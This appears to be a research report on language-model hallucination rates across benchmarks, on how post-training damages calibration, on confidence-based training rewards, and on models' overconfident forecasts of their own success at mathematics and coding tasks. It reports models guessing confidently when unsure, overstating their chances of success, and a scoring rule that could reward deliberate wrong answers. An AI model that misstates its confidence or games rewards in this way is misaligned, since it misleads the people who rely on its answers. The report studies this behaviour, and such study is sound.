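The share of wrong answers fell from 31% with Claude 4.1 Opus to 24% with Claude Fable 5.1, entirely because the newer model answered more questions correctly. On the questions each model didn't get right, Fable 5.1 gave a false answer much more often than 4.1 Opus, which did so 48% of the time. At that rate, Fable 5.1 would have got only about 16% of all the questions wrong.

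According to Artificial Analysis (2026), accuracy rose from 65.4% for Fable 5 to 67.2% for its immediate successor, Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Fable 5.1 therefore gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions. The index didn't change, but an accuracy leaderboard would show a new record. This is the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe, although the figures can't show whether anyone at Anthropic was responding to it.

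*Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy in June 2026 but 15th for hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed its lead on the index mainly to accuracy. Claude Opus 5 showed a similar pattern. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* (The Decoder) reports that it scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, but that its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when unsure. Since its index score rose despite the higher hallucination rate, it gained more right answers than wrong ones, and most users would probably accept that trade.

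GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard in April 2026 but came third on the index because it answered nearly everything. Its hallucination rate was 86%, compared with a reported 28% for GLM-5.2 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, both open Chinese models. How often models guess evidently varies a lot between developers, even at similar dates and with broadly similar methods, which suggests that it depends on choices made in training.

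### Upgrades that cut guessing

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model of its time, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that its hallucination rate at launch was 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. It was more accurate than its predecessor but just as likely to guess when it lacked the right answer. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was about as accurate (55% against 56%), but Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard in March 2026 gave it an index of 33 against 16. Compared with Gemini 3 Pro, it gave about 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and one fewer right answer.

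That is a far better trade-off than the one Yona and colleagues simulated, where a typical model had to withhold about half of its right answers to remove most of its errors. Either Gemini was unusually good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, or it had also learned new facts that made up for the right answers it now withheld. We can't tell which from the scores.

OpenAI made a similar improvement half a year later. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. If Astra's index at this setting was close to the 44 it scored with slightly less reasoning, then wrong answers halved, from about 38% of questions for Sol to about 19% for Astra, and correct answers rose from about 59% to about 63%.

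These upgrades are quite strong evidence for one part of the scoring view. If models guess from habit, training should be able to reduce guessing without making them less accurate, and it did so twice. The upgrades are weaker evidence that benchmark scores caused the habit. OpenAI's researchers published that explanation in September 2025, but the company's main models kept guessing at least as much for most of the following year, at rates of 81%, 86% and 92%. This may show how strong the incentive is, but it's also what we would expect if the cause lay elsewhere and OpenAI took a year to find it.

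OpenAI's own figure for Astra is much lower. Its launch post gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol on an internal test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI changed these to 2% and 9.4% when it republished the post, and later changed them back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits the number of test items. Astra hallucinated much less than Sol on both OpenAI's test and Artificial Analysis's. But nobody outside OpenAI can say what the 4.2% is a percentage of, so it is hard to compare with the 51% that Artificial Analysis reported for Astra.

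### The latest figures

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the questions. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that version 1.1 has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy and the 600 that the company had published. Most models score lower on the new set, and the scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. The new version has both public and private questions, and across 86 models the average difference between scores on the two was only 0.2 points, so there is no sign that developers had trained their models on the public ones.

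By December, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with an accuracy of 79% and a net score (the new name for the index) of 67. This implies that it gave wrong answers to 12% of the questions, out of the 21% it didn't get right, for a hallucination rate of about 57%. Fable 5.1 got 24% wrong on the older and generally easier questions, so the improvement is almost certainly real. But when Fable 5.2 doesn't know an answer, it still makes one up more often than not, despite the instruction to abstain.

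Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates, both at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, was third at 8%. Carbon's 4% is for its medium reasoning setting. Its high setting isn't in the top three, so if Artificial Analysis listed it, its rate was probably 8% or more. The difference between settings may explain why some other reports give Carbon's rate as 4.2% and others as 11.4%.

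Unlike the smallest models, Carbon probably doesn't get its 4% rate by declining most questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) placed it first on AA-Omniscience in October, when the company weighted accuracy twice as heavily as the hallucination rate. But Carbon must know less than Fable 5.2 or decline more questions it could answer. The top three net scores in December all belonged to versions of Fable 5.2, and the lowest of them was 64. To score no higher than that with a 4% rate, Carbon can have answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly.

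| On 100 questions (version 1.1) | Right | Wrong | No full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum reasoning | 79 | about 12 | about 9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium reasoning | at most about 66 | fewer than 5 | at least about 30 |

Which of them is better depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Fable 5.2 would be more useful to someone who can check the answers, but a person who can't might well prefer Carbon. No OpenAI model, including GPT-6.2 Astra, was in the top three for accuracy, net score or hallucination rate.

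Models can also have low hallucination rates on other kinds of questions. Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about one person, the report's author, and checked the replies for false claims. Several models made up nothing, including the GPT-5 family, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One biography is a tiny sample, but the result differs sharply from AA-Omniscience, where Gemini 2.5 Flash had a hallucination rate of 88%. A likely reason is that an unfamiliar name makes a model decline to answer, as Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whereas a hard question about a familiar law or programming language doesn't.

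### Whether the scores have started to change behaviour

Kalai and colleagues wanted prominent leaderboards to penalise wrong answers, and this has happened to a limited extent. AA-Omniscience counts towards the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models. Accuracy on the benchmark makes up 10% of the index and the hallucination rate 5%. Under these weights, Model A from the earlier example would earn 6.5 points and Model B 7.75, so the more cautious model would score higher. By the same calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon would beat Fable 5.2 with an accuracy of little more than 50%.

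A developer can now move up a well-known ranking by making its model guess less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations, and Argon drew level with GPT-6 Astra in that ranking. Artificial Analysis has also made a test of legal work stricter. A document now gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

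It is unclear whether the new scores caused the recent falls. The timing fits for Google and OpenAI but fits poorly for Anthropic, whose Fable 5.1 guessed more than Fable 5 even though AA-Omniscience was already in the index. The penalty is also small. Hallucination counts for 5% of the index, and a developer could lose all of that and make up the points elsewhere, since most of the index still consists of tasks that a model either completes or doesn't. A better test would be whether models from developers that adopt such scores internally start to abstain more on benchmarks that don't reward abstaining.

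### Web search and long conversations

The AA-Omniscience results are all for models working from memory, while many people now use assistants that can search the web. Searching should help most with the obscure facts that models tend to invent, but it works better if the model already knows something about the subject. The AA-Omniscience launch post gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in context clearly means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that doesn't know this may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and base its answer on irrelevant pages.

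A model with a search tool also has to detect when it needs to search. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low accuracy and a low hallucination rate, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may suit this kind of work, because a model that detects a gap in its knowledge can look up the answer instead of guessing.

*HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, compares models with and without search. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Follow-up questions let early mistakes spread, as they did in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Models must cite a source for their factual claims, and an automated judge finds and reads the source, then decides whether it supports the claim.

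Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the best result, but it still hallucinated about 30% of the time, compared with about 60% without search. Many of the errors that remained with search were claims that the cited source did not support. Opus 4.5 was a leading model in late 2025, and newer models may well do better.

These remaining errors fit the scoring view less well. Some may be guesses made after a search failed, which the view predicts. But when a model misreports a real source it has found, it already has the information, so the mistake is closer to a closed-domain error. Penalizing wrong answers to short factual questions might not train the model to use sources more accurately.

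A Stanford study of how long reported weaknesses of language models last found that fabricated citations, still common in GPT-4, had nearly disappeared in the newest models. Naboulsi's high figures from 2026 are for openly available models, so they don't contradict this. Models may have improved faster on citations than on other facts because anyone can check whether an article exists, so a fake one embarrasses the developer and is easy to penalise in training. If so, progress on citations is a poor guide to progress on claims that take an expert to check.

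## Does post-training damage a model's sense of its own reliability?

Post-training made GPT-4 more truthful, but it made the model's answer probabilities a worse guide to its accuracy. Most later studies of open models have found the same side effect. It seems avoidable, because researchers have made models' confidence more reliable by having the reward depend on it.

### GPT-4's two calibration plots

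OpenAI published two calibration plots of GPT-4, one from before post-training and one from after, both on the same subset of the MMLU exam questions. For each question, OpenAI recorded the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. It grouped these probabilities into bands and calculated how often the options in each band were right. A question where GPT-4 gave 70% to A, 20% to B, 7% to C and 3% to D added four entries to the plot. If a model is perfectly calibrated, options given about 20% are right about 20% of the time, and every band falls on the plot's diagonal.

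The base model's bands lie close to the diagonal, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, they lie far from it, and the ECE rises to 0.074.

Post-training barely changed GPT-4's average score on the multiple-choice parts of a separate set of exams, such as the LSAT and various AP tests. The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%, although scores on individual exams rose or fell by up to 13 points. Post-training therefore seems to have changed the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to the options more than how often its first choice was right.

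The plots cover only one test in one format. They are based on answer probabilities, so they can't show whether GPT-4's stated confidence became less well calibrated. Tian and colleagues found that this stated confidence was better calibrated than their estimates of the answer probabilities. The plots also don't show how well GPT-4's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported the loss of calibration without analysing how the probabilities had shifted.

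### How hallucinations can fall while calibration gets worse

Suppose a base model answers 100 questions with an average confidence of 60% and gets 60 right. After post-training, it gets 70 right with an average confidence of 95%. False answers drop from 40 to 30, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 0 to 25 points.

OpenAI's training against hallucination targeted only the false statements. For closed-domain hallucinations, GPT-4 rewrote its own answers, and OpenAI kept the original and the rewrite as a pair once GPT-4 could find no more hallucinations in the rewrite. The reward model learned from these pairs to prefer the rewrite. For the doctor's note with an invented BMI, a pair would consist of the note with the figure and a version without it. Training on many such pairs should make GPT-4 less likely to invent figures. But a pair records only which response is better,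 not how often GPT-4 is right when it is 80% sure, so there is no reason to expect this training to improve calibration.

### How rewards can sharpen probabilities

OpenAI did not explain why calibration got worse. A likely explanation, which is not OpenAI's, comes from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. In the usual form of RLHF, the model earns a reward for its answers but pays a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. Training looks for the probabilities *π* that maximise

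$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here *r*(*y*) is the reward for answer *y*, *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) is the answer's probability before this training, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero, while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1, gives

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

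With two possible answers, training multiplies the odds between them by exp(Δ*r*/*β*), where Δ*r* is the difference in reward. Suppose the base model splits its probability 60/40, odds of 1.5, and the likelier answer's reward is higher by 1. With *β* = 0.5, the odds are multiplied by e², or about 7.4, to reach about 11. The likelier answer's probability rises to about 92%, although training added no information about which answer is right. If the base model was well calibrated, answers of this kind are still right only 60% of the time. If the reward had favoured the other answer by the same amount, that answer's probability would have risen from 40% to about 83%.

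This can happen even when the reward is unbiased. Suppose a perfect grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Over many questions of this kind, the likelier answer earns 0.6 on average and the other earns 0.4, a difference of 0.2. With *β* = 0.1, the probability of the likelier answer again rises to 92%. If the model samples answers according to their probabilities, the share of right ones increases from 52% to about 58%. Hallucinations become rarer, as they did in GPT-4, but confidence rises much more than accuracy.

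This shows where training would end if it ran to completion, but developers stop earlier in practice. OpenAI reports that it used a standard algorithm called PPO but does not report the size of the penalty, so no one outside the company can calculate the effect for GPT-4. Other causes may have contributed. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites a finding by Leng and colleagues that reward models often prefer confident responses whether or not they are correct.

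Pre-training tends to correct overconfidence, because a model can lower its loss by giving less probability to answers it favours too strongly. Kalai and colleagues use this argument for a weak kind of calibration, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use a similar one for confidence in the meaning of an answer. Post-training with an ordinary reward for right answers lacks this correction, because the reward is the same whether the model gave the answer a probability of 60% or 99%.

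### The same effect in later models

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense ran nearly the same comparison as OpenAI on six open models. They tested each post-trained model twice, once with the plain prompt they used for the base model and once in its chat format, which marks the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant.

| MMLU | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: post-trained, chat | ECE: base | ECE: post-trained, plain | ECE: post-trained, chat |
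|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

After post-training, all six models were more accurate but less well calibrated. Their average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.22, and about five sixths of the increase appeared even without the chat format. The effect varied a lot between models. Llama 3.1 70B lost fairly little calibration, while the smaller Gemma model became severely overconfident.

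Stated confidence also got worse, which OpenAI's plots could not show. When the researchers asked for a percentage for each of the four options in turn, the average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained ones. But 0.39 is already very poor, so the base models' stated confidence was unreliable before post-training, although their answer probabilities were good.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that the post-trained models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, the difference averaged 18 points. Showing a model its own answer as if the user had suggested it lowered the ECE by 0.18, with no retraining. This is probably worth doing, but it may only lower the model's confidence across the board, which helps any overconfident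 model without making it better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found the effect in every language tested, including ones unlikely to appear in the post-training data. This suggests a general change in how models assign probability, as the sharpening explanation would predict.

The effect also appears outside multiple choice, when models write their own answers. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, whereas post-trained models were not.

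Base models were also not reliably calibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues predicted this, because pre-training can adjust a model's confidence only if the model can already estimate which answer it will reach, and it often can't do so before working through the problem. They fully prove only one of the three steps in their theory, but the experiments fit the theory well. The experiments also suggest that reasoning itself can harm this kind of calibration, even without reinforcement learning.

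### Errors at high confidence

Poor calibration does the most harm when a model gives wrong answers a very high probability, because software that flags doubtful answers will miss them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted such errors in five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, before and after post-training. On 22,267 trivia questions, the base models each gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%. The post-trained versions each gave between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times.

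These multiples overstate the change, because the post-trained models also gave many more right answers at this level. The paper's counts imply that 3% to 4% of the base models' answers at 95% or above were wrong, compared with 11% to 26% after post-training. The higher error rate is still a serious problem for anyone who assumes that answers at 95% are safe to rely on.

Part of the increase may come from the way chat models phrase their answers. If a model gives a name a probability of 30% but surrounds it with nine predictable words at close to 100%, the average token probability (the tenth root of the product) is about 89%. When Huang and colleagues tested three models without the chat format, only 15% to 51% of the increase remained. These counts don't support their conclusion that changes to the models' parameters explain most of the effect. Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 points in the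 five post-trained models, whereas it rose on MMLU, another sign that the format affected the results.

The paper also offers an explanation for the overconfidence, which concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF that trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. The training signal never quite reaches zero, however strongly the model already prefers the better reply, so further training keeps widening the gap. (This holds for pairs that always have the same label. If raters disagree about a pair, the gap settles at a finite size.)

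To test this, Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the same pairs for up to ten rounds. Confident errors rose from 1,630 after one round to 2,409 after eight, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. Limiting how far the gap could grow reduced confident errors at the eighth round by 35% and kept accuracy at 47.6%. But the limit removed only 2.4% of these errors after a single round, so it mainly prevents damage from very long training. Even with the limit, the expected calibration error still rose from 0.279 after one round to 0.363 after ten.

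### What post-training destroys and what it leaves

A model could become overconfident and still be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Developers could then correct the overconfidence by rescaling its confidence scores.

Some results suggest that this information survives post-training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) applied ordinary reinforcement learning to a small Qwen3 model and found that its ranking ability hardly changed (its AUROC was 0.806 before and 0.809 after). Good calibration returned after further training on examples, including correct solutions the model had written. Like pre-training, this kind of training rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its data.

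Huang and colleagues found a much greater loss. Semantic entropy, the spread of meanings among sampled answers, had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51 on post-trained ones, which is close to chance. Farquhar and colleagues had measured 0.79 on chat models, so post-training can't always do this much damage. The low score does fit another of Huang and colleagues' findings. When they sampled the answers again, 68% of the post-trained models' confident errors came back unchanged, and semantic entropy misses repeated errors.

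### Rewarding honest confidence

If the trouble is that the reward ignores confidence, an obvious remedy is to include it. The reward then has to make honesty the best policy. Scoring rules with this property are called proper, and the Brier score is one of them. Suppose an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states a confidence of *q*. The expected Brier penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 \;=\; (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

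The last term does not depend on *q*, so the penalty is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Overstating or understating confidence increases the penalty.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built a training method on this, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers and then states its confidence. It gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. The expected reward simplifies to

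$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the model's expected reward is 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, 0.27 if it states 90% and 0.20 if it states 100%. When the stated confidence matches the true chance of being right, *p*, the expected reward is *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Under the usual right-or-wrong reward, the expected reward would be 0.6 whatever confidence the model stated.

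The logarithmic penalty is also proper, but it would not work here because it can reward deliberate mistakes. If a model answers with an honest confidence of 60%, its expected logarithmic penalty is 0.67, which outweighs the 0.6 points the answer earns on average. The model would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and state 0% confidence, for a total of 0. With the Brier penalty, a deliberate wrong answer also earns 0, but an honest attempt always earns more on average.

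Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have incomplete evidence. They also tested it on six other question sets, covering trivia, math, science and common sense.

| Stated confidence | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Six other sets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
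|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37, but evidently only because the model got more answers right. After training, its stated confidence was evidently close to 100% on almost every answer. A model that was right 63% of the time and whose stated confidence was always 100% would have an ECE of exactly 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. The figures for the other six datasets also fit this pattern.

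That model still had useful information about its errors. The probabilities it assigned to its answers had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, even though its stated confidence was no better than chance. This is good evidence that models can hold information they don't express, and in this case a different reward was enough to make the model express much of it.

Changing the reward improved calibration more than prompting the model to think about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues prompted the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 without this analysis.

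On new subjects, the RLCR model's ECE of 0.21 is about half the base model's but still high, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the method creates the right incentive but doesn't guarantee a calibrated model. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by having models state confidence in their reasoning as well as in their answers.

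### A small model against GPT-5

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to abstain whenever its confidence was below a threshold chosen by the user. They used the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks as the training reward. Each prompt stated a threshold and the matching penalty for a wrong answer.

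Training with a stated penalty didn't work. The model abstained at about the same rate whatever threshold the prompt gave, and it abstained too much even when wrong answers carried no penalty. Stating a penalty may therefore be a poor way to train models, at least at this size, even if it is a fair way to test them.

The researchers then had the model state its confidence and applied the threshold afterwards. They rescaled the rewards for answering and abstaining and averaged them over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The result is exactly the RLCR reward, which can therefore also be derived from the needs of users with different risk tolerances.

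After training on math problems, the small model beat GPT-5 on a measure of how much abstaining helps on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. The measure is the logarithm of how many times higher the model's ratio of right to wrong answers is when averaged over all thresholds than when the model answers everything. The last two columns below are derived from the published accuracies and gains, assuming natural logarithms.

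| BeyondAIME | Accuracy | AUROC | Gain | Right per wrong: answering everything | Right per wrong: over all thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.101 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for calibration | 38.5% | 0.883 | 0.806 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| o4-mini | 52.7% | 0.738 | 0.515 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.207 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

By abstaining, the small model more than doubled its ratio of right answers to wrong ones (a gain of 0.806), while GPT-5 improved its ratio by only about a quarter. GPT-5 still gave more right answers per wrong one because it was much better at math. The comparison favours the small model, which was trained on math problems with this reward, whereas the researchers only asked GPT-5 to state its confidence. The fairer comparison, with the same small model after ordinary reinforcement learning, shows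 a large benefit from the reward.

The critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict the reward, gave an even better signal, with a gain of 1.202 when its prediction was used as the confidence. So ordinary reinforcement learning with PPO already produces a good estimate of whether an answer will succeed, but developers normally don't show that estimate to users.

Wu and colleagues also tested the math-trained model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without further training. Its AUROC was 0.704, up from 0.561 for the original Qwen3-4B, so some of what it had learned about confidence carried over to a very different subject. Its calibration remained poor. It answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, and its calibration error of 0.459 implies that its average stated confidence was around 50%. GPT-5 did better on every measure, with an AUROC of 0.838 and a calibration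 error of 0.098.

The leading models in this test differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a calibration error of 0.451 and an AUROC of 0.556, little better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in between, and did better when it reasoned first (0.200 and 0.783) than when it didn't (0.318 and 0.748). All of these models went through extensive post-training, so how much a model's stated confidence can be trusted probably depends on what its developer chose to reward. Outsiders can't check whether post-training made any of them worse, because the developers have not released the base models.

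## Can models predict whether they will succeed at a task?

Most of the confidence figures so far are for short answers, often ones the model has already written. Success on a long task is harder to predict because the model has no answer to inspect yet, and the outcome depends on many later steps, what the tools return and how much time the model gets. These predictions matter more once models choose their own work, because a model that overrates its chances will waste computing time on tasks it can't do and may attempt tasks where failure does damage.

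Getting a real forecast on a short problem is also hard when a model reasons before it replies, because it can solve the problem while deciding how confident to be. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) reports that reasoning models did this on math questions. Long tasks avoid this difficulty because a model can't finish them before giving its forecast.

### The hundred conjectures

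The most demanding test so far comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved shapes using differential equations. They told it to choose conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions, half of them little known and half somewhat known. On August 12, 2026, the model gave each conjecture a probability of success. It worked on them until September 1 with web search, computation and parallel copies of itself, some of which checked the others' work.

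An audit removed 13 conjectures. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, including two that the model had solved while compiling the list. The other five had faulty statements. For two of these, the model correctly answered the question as written by exploiting a missing condition.

The model resolved 9 of the remaining 87, and the researchers formalised the results in the proof checker Lean. (Where Lean's library lacks a piece of geometry, the formal proof takes it as given.)

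| Forecast | Conjectures | Average forecast | Resolved | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |
| All | 87 | 61.7% | 9 | 10.3% |

If its forecasts had been right, the model would have resolved about 54 tasks. It was overconfident in every band, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.513. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351. It would have scored 0.25 by forecasting 50% every time and 0.093 by forecasting 10%.

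The forecasts were more useful for choosing between problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more (about 24%), and 5 of the other 70 (about 7%). A mathematician with limited time would do well to start with the highest-rated conjectures, though most of those attempts would probably still fail.

High forecasts often reflected real mathematical structure that the model could exploit. But according to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof. For example, it gave itself an 85% chance on a conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid. It reduced the problem to whether two particular quantities have the right sign, but could not settle that.

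### What selection does to the result

The list contains only conjectures to which the model gave at least a 50% chance of success, so even a forecaster with no general bias could look overconfident on it. Suppose each of 600 conjectures has a 10% chance of success, and a model randomly assigns forecasts of 60% to 100 of them and 0% to the other 500. Its average forecast is 10%, which is correct. But if it lists only the 100 conjectures with 60% forecasts, about 10% of them will succeed.

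A calibrated model would resolve 60% of the conjectures it rates at 60%, even if only its high forecasts were selected. The study therefore shows that this model's high forecasts can't be taken literally, but not that the model overrates its chances on conjectures in general, because there are no forecasts below 50% to check.

One can estimate how much noise it would take for selection to explain the whole gap. If the forecasts are right on average over everything the model considered, and success rises with the forecast in a straight line, then conjectures with forecast *f* succeed at the rate

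$$s(f) = m + \lambda\,(f - m)$$

Here *m* is the average success rate over all the conjectures considered, and *λ* is the share of the variance in the forsecasts that reflects real differences between conjectures. With the study's averages, *f* = 0.617 and *s* = 0.103, *λ* is at most 0.17, whatever *m* is. At least 83% of the variance would then have to be noise, and within the list, success rates should rise by at most 0.17 points for each extra point of forecast. A straight line fitted to the 87 results rises by about 0.7. This suggests that the model was also too optimistic overall, but the fitted slope is a very rough estimate because it rests on nine successes.

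The evidence for useful ranking is weaker than the AUROC suggests. If the forecasts carried no information, the top 17 would still include four or more of the nine successes about 7% of the time. The successes also weren't independent, since two lines of argument produced five of them. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for related problems, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes chance (0.5). Eight of the nine successes were among the lesser-known conjectures. The model had given the ninth, a better-known one, a 50% chance, the lowest forecast allowed.

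Khaitan and colleagues also do not report how much work the model did on each conjecture. If it did more work on the ones it ranked highest, its ranking would look better than it was. The study covers only one model and one field.

Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* shows a way to avoid some of these difficulties. Bloom, a mathematician, chose 68 open problems, and five AI models each had a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of the problems and the others resolved none. Collecting forecasts on a fixed list like this would keep the model from selecting the problems and would even out the effort. But with so few successes, it would take a much longer list to measure how well the forecasts rank the problems.

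### Coding tasks the models did not choose

Models are also overconfident on tasks that other people pick. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, gave three models only the description of a command-line task, such as configuring a server, and asked how likely they were to succeed. On two benchmarks, the large open model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 points. Two small models overestimated theirs by more, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

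The gaps were wider on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a second copy of each model estimate the chance of success on 100 of these tasks, both before and after the attempt. The second copy could read the code but not run it before the attempt, and could also see the finished repair afterwards.

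| | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Models overestimated their success by 34 to 55 points on randomly sampled tasks, which makes it less likely that selection explains most of the 51-point gap on the conjectures. Success was rare in both studies, and a low success rate leaves more room for overestimation.

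The AUROC was slightly lower for all three models when they made their estimates after seeing a repair rather than before attempting one. None of the differences is statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude only that seeing the repair didn't help much. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success before the attempt, because it would need to know the exact name of a browser setting. The estimate rose to 82% after it saw a plausible repair, but the repair failed. Telling the reviewing copy of the model to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. For GPT-5.2 Codex, it did so only by lowering all the estimates about equally, which one could do without asking the model again.

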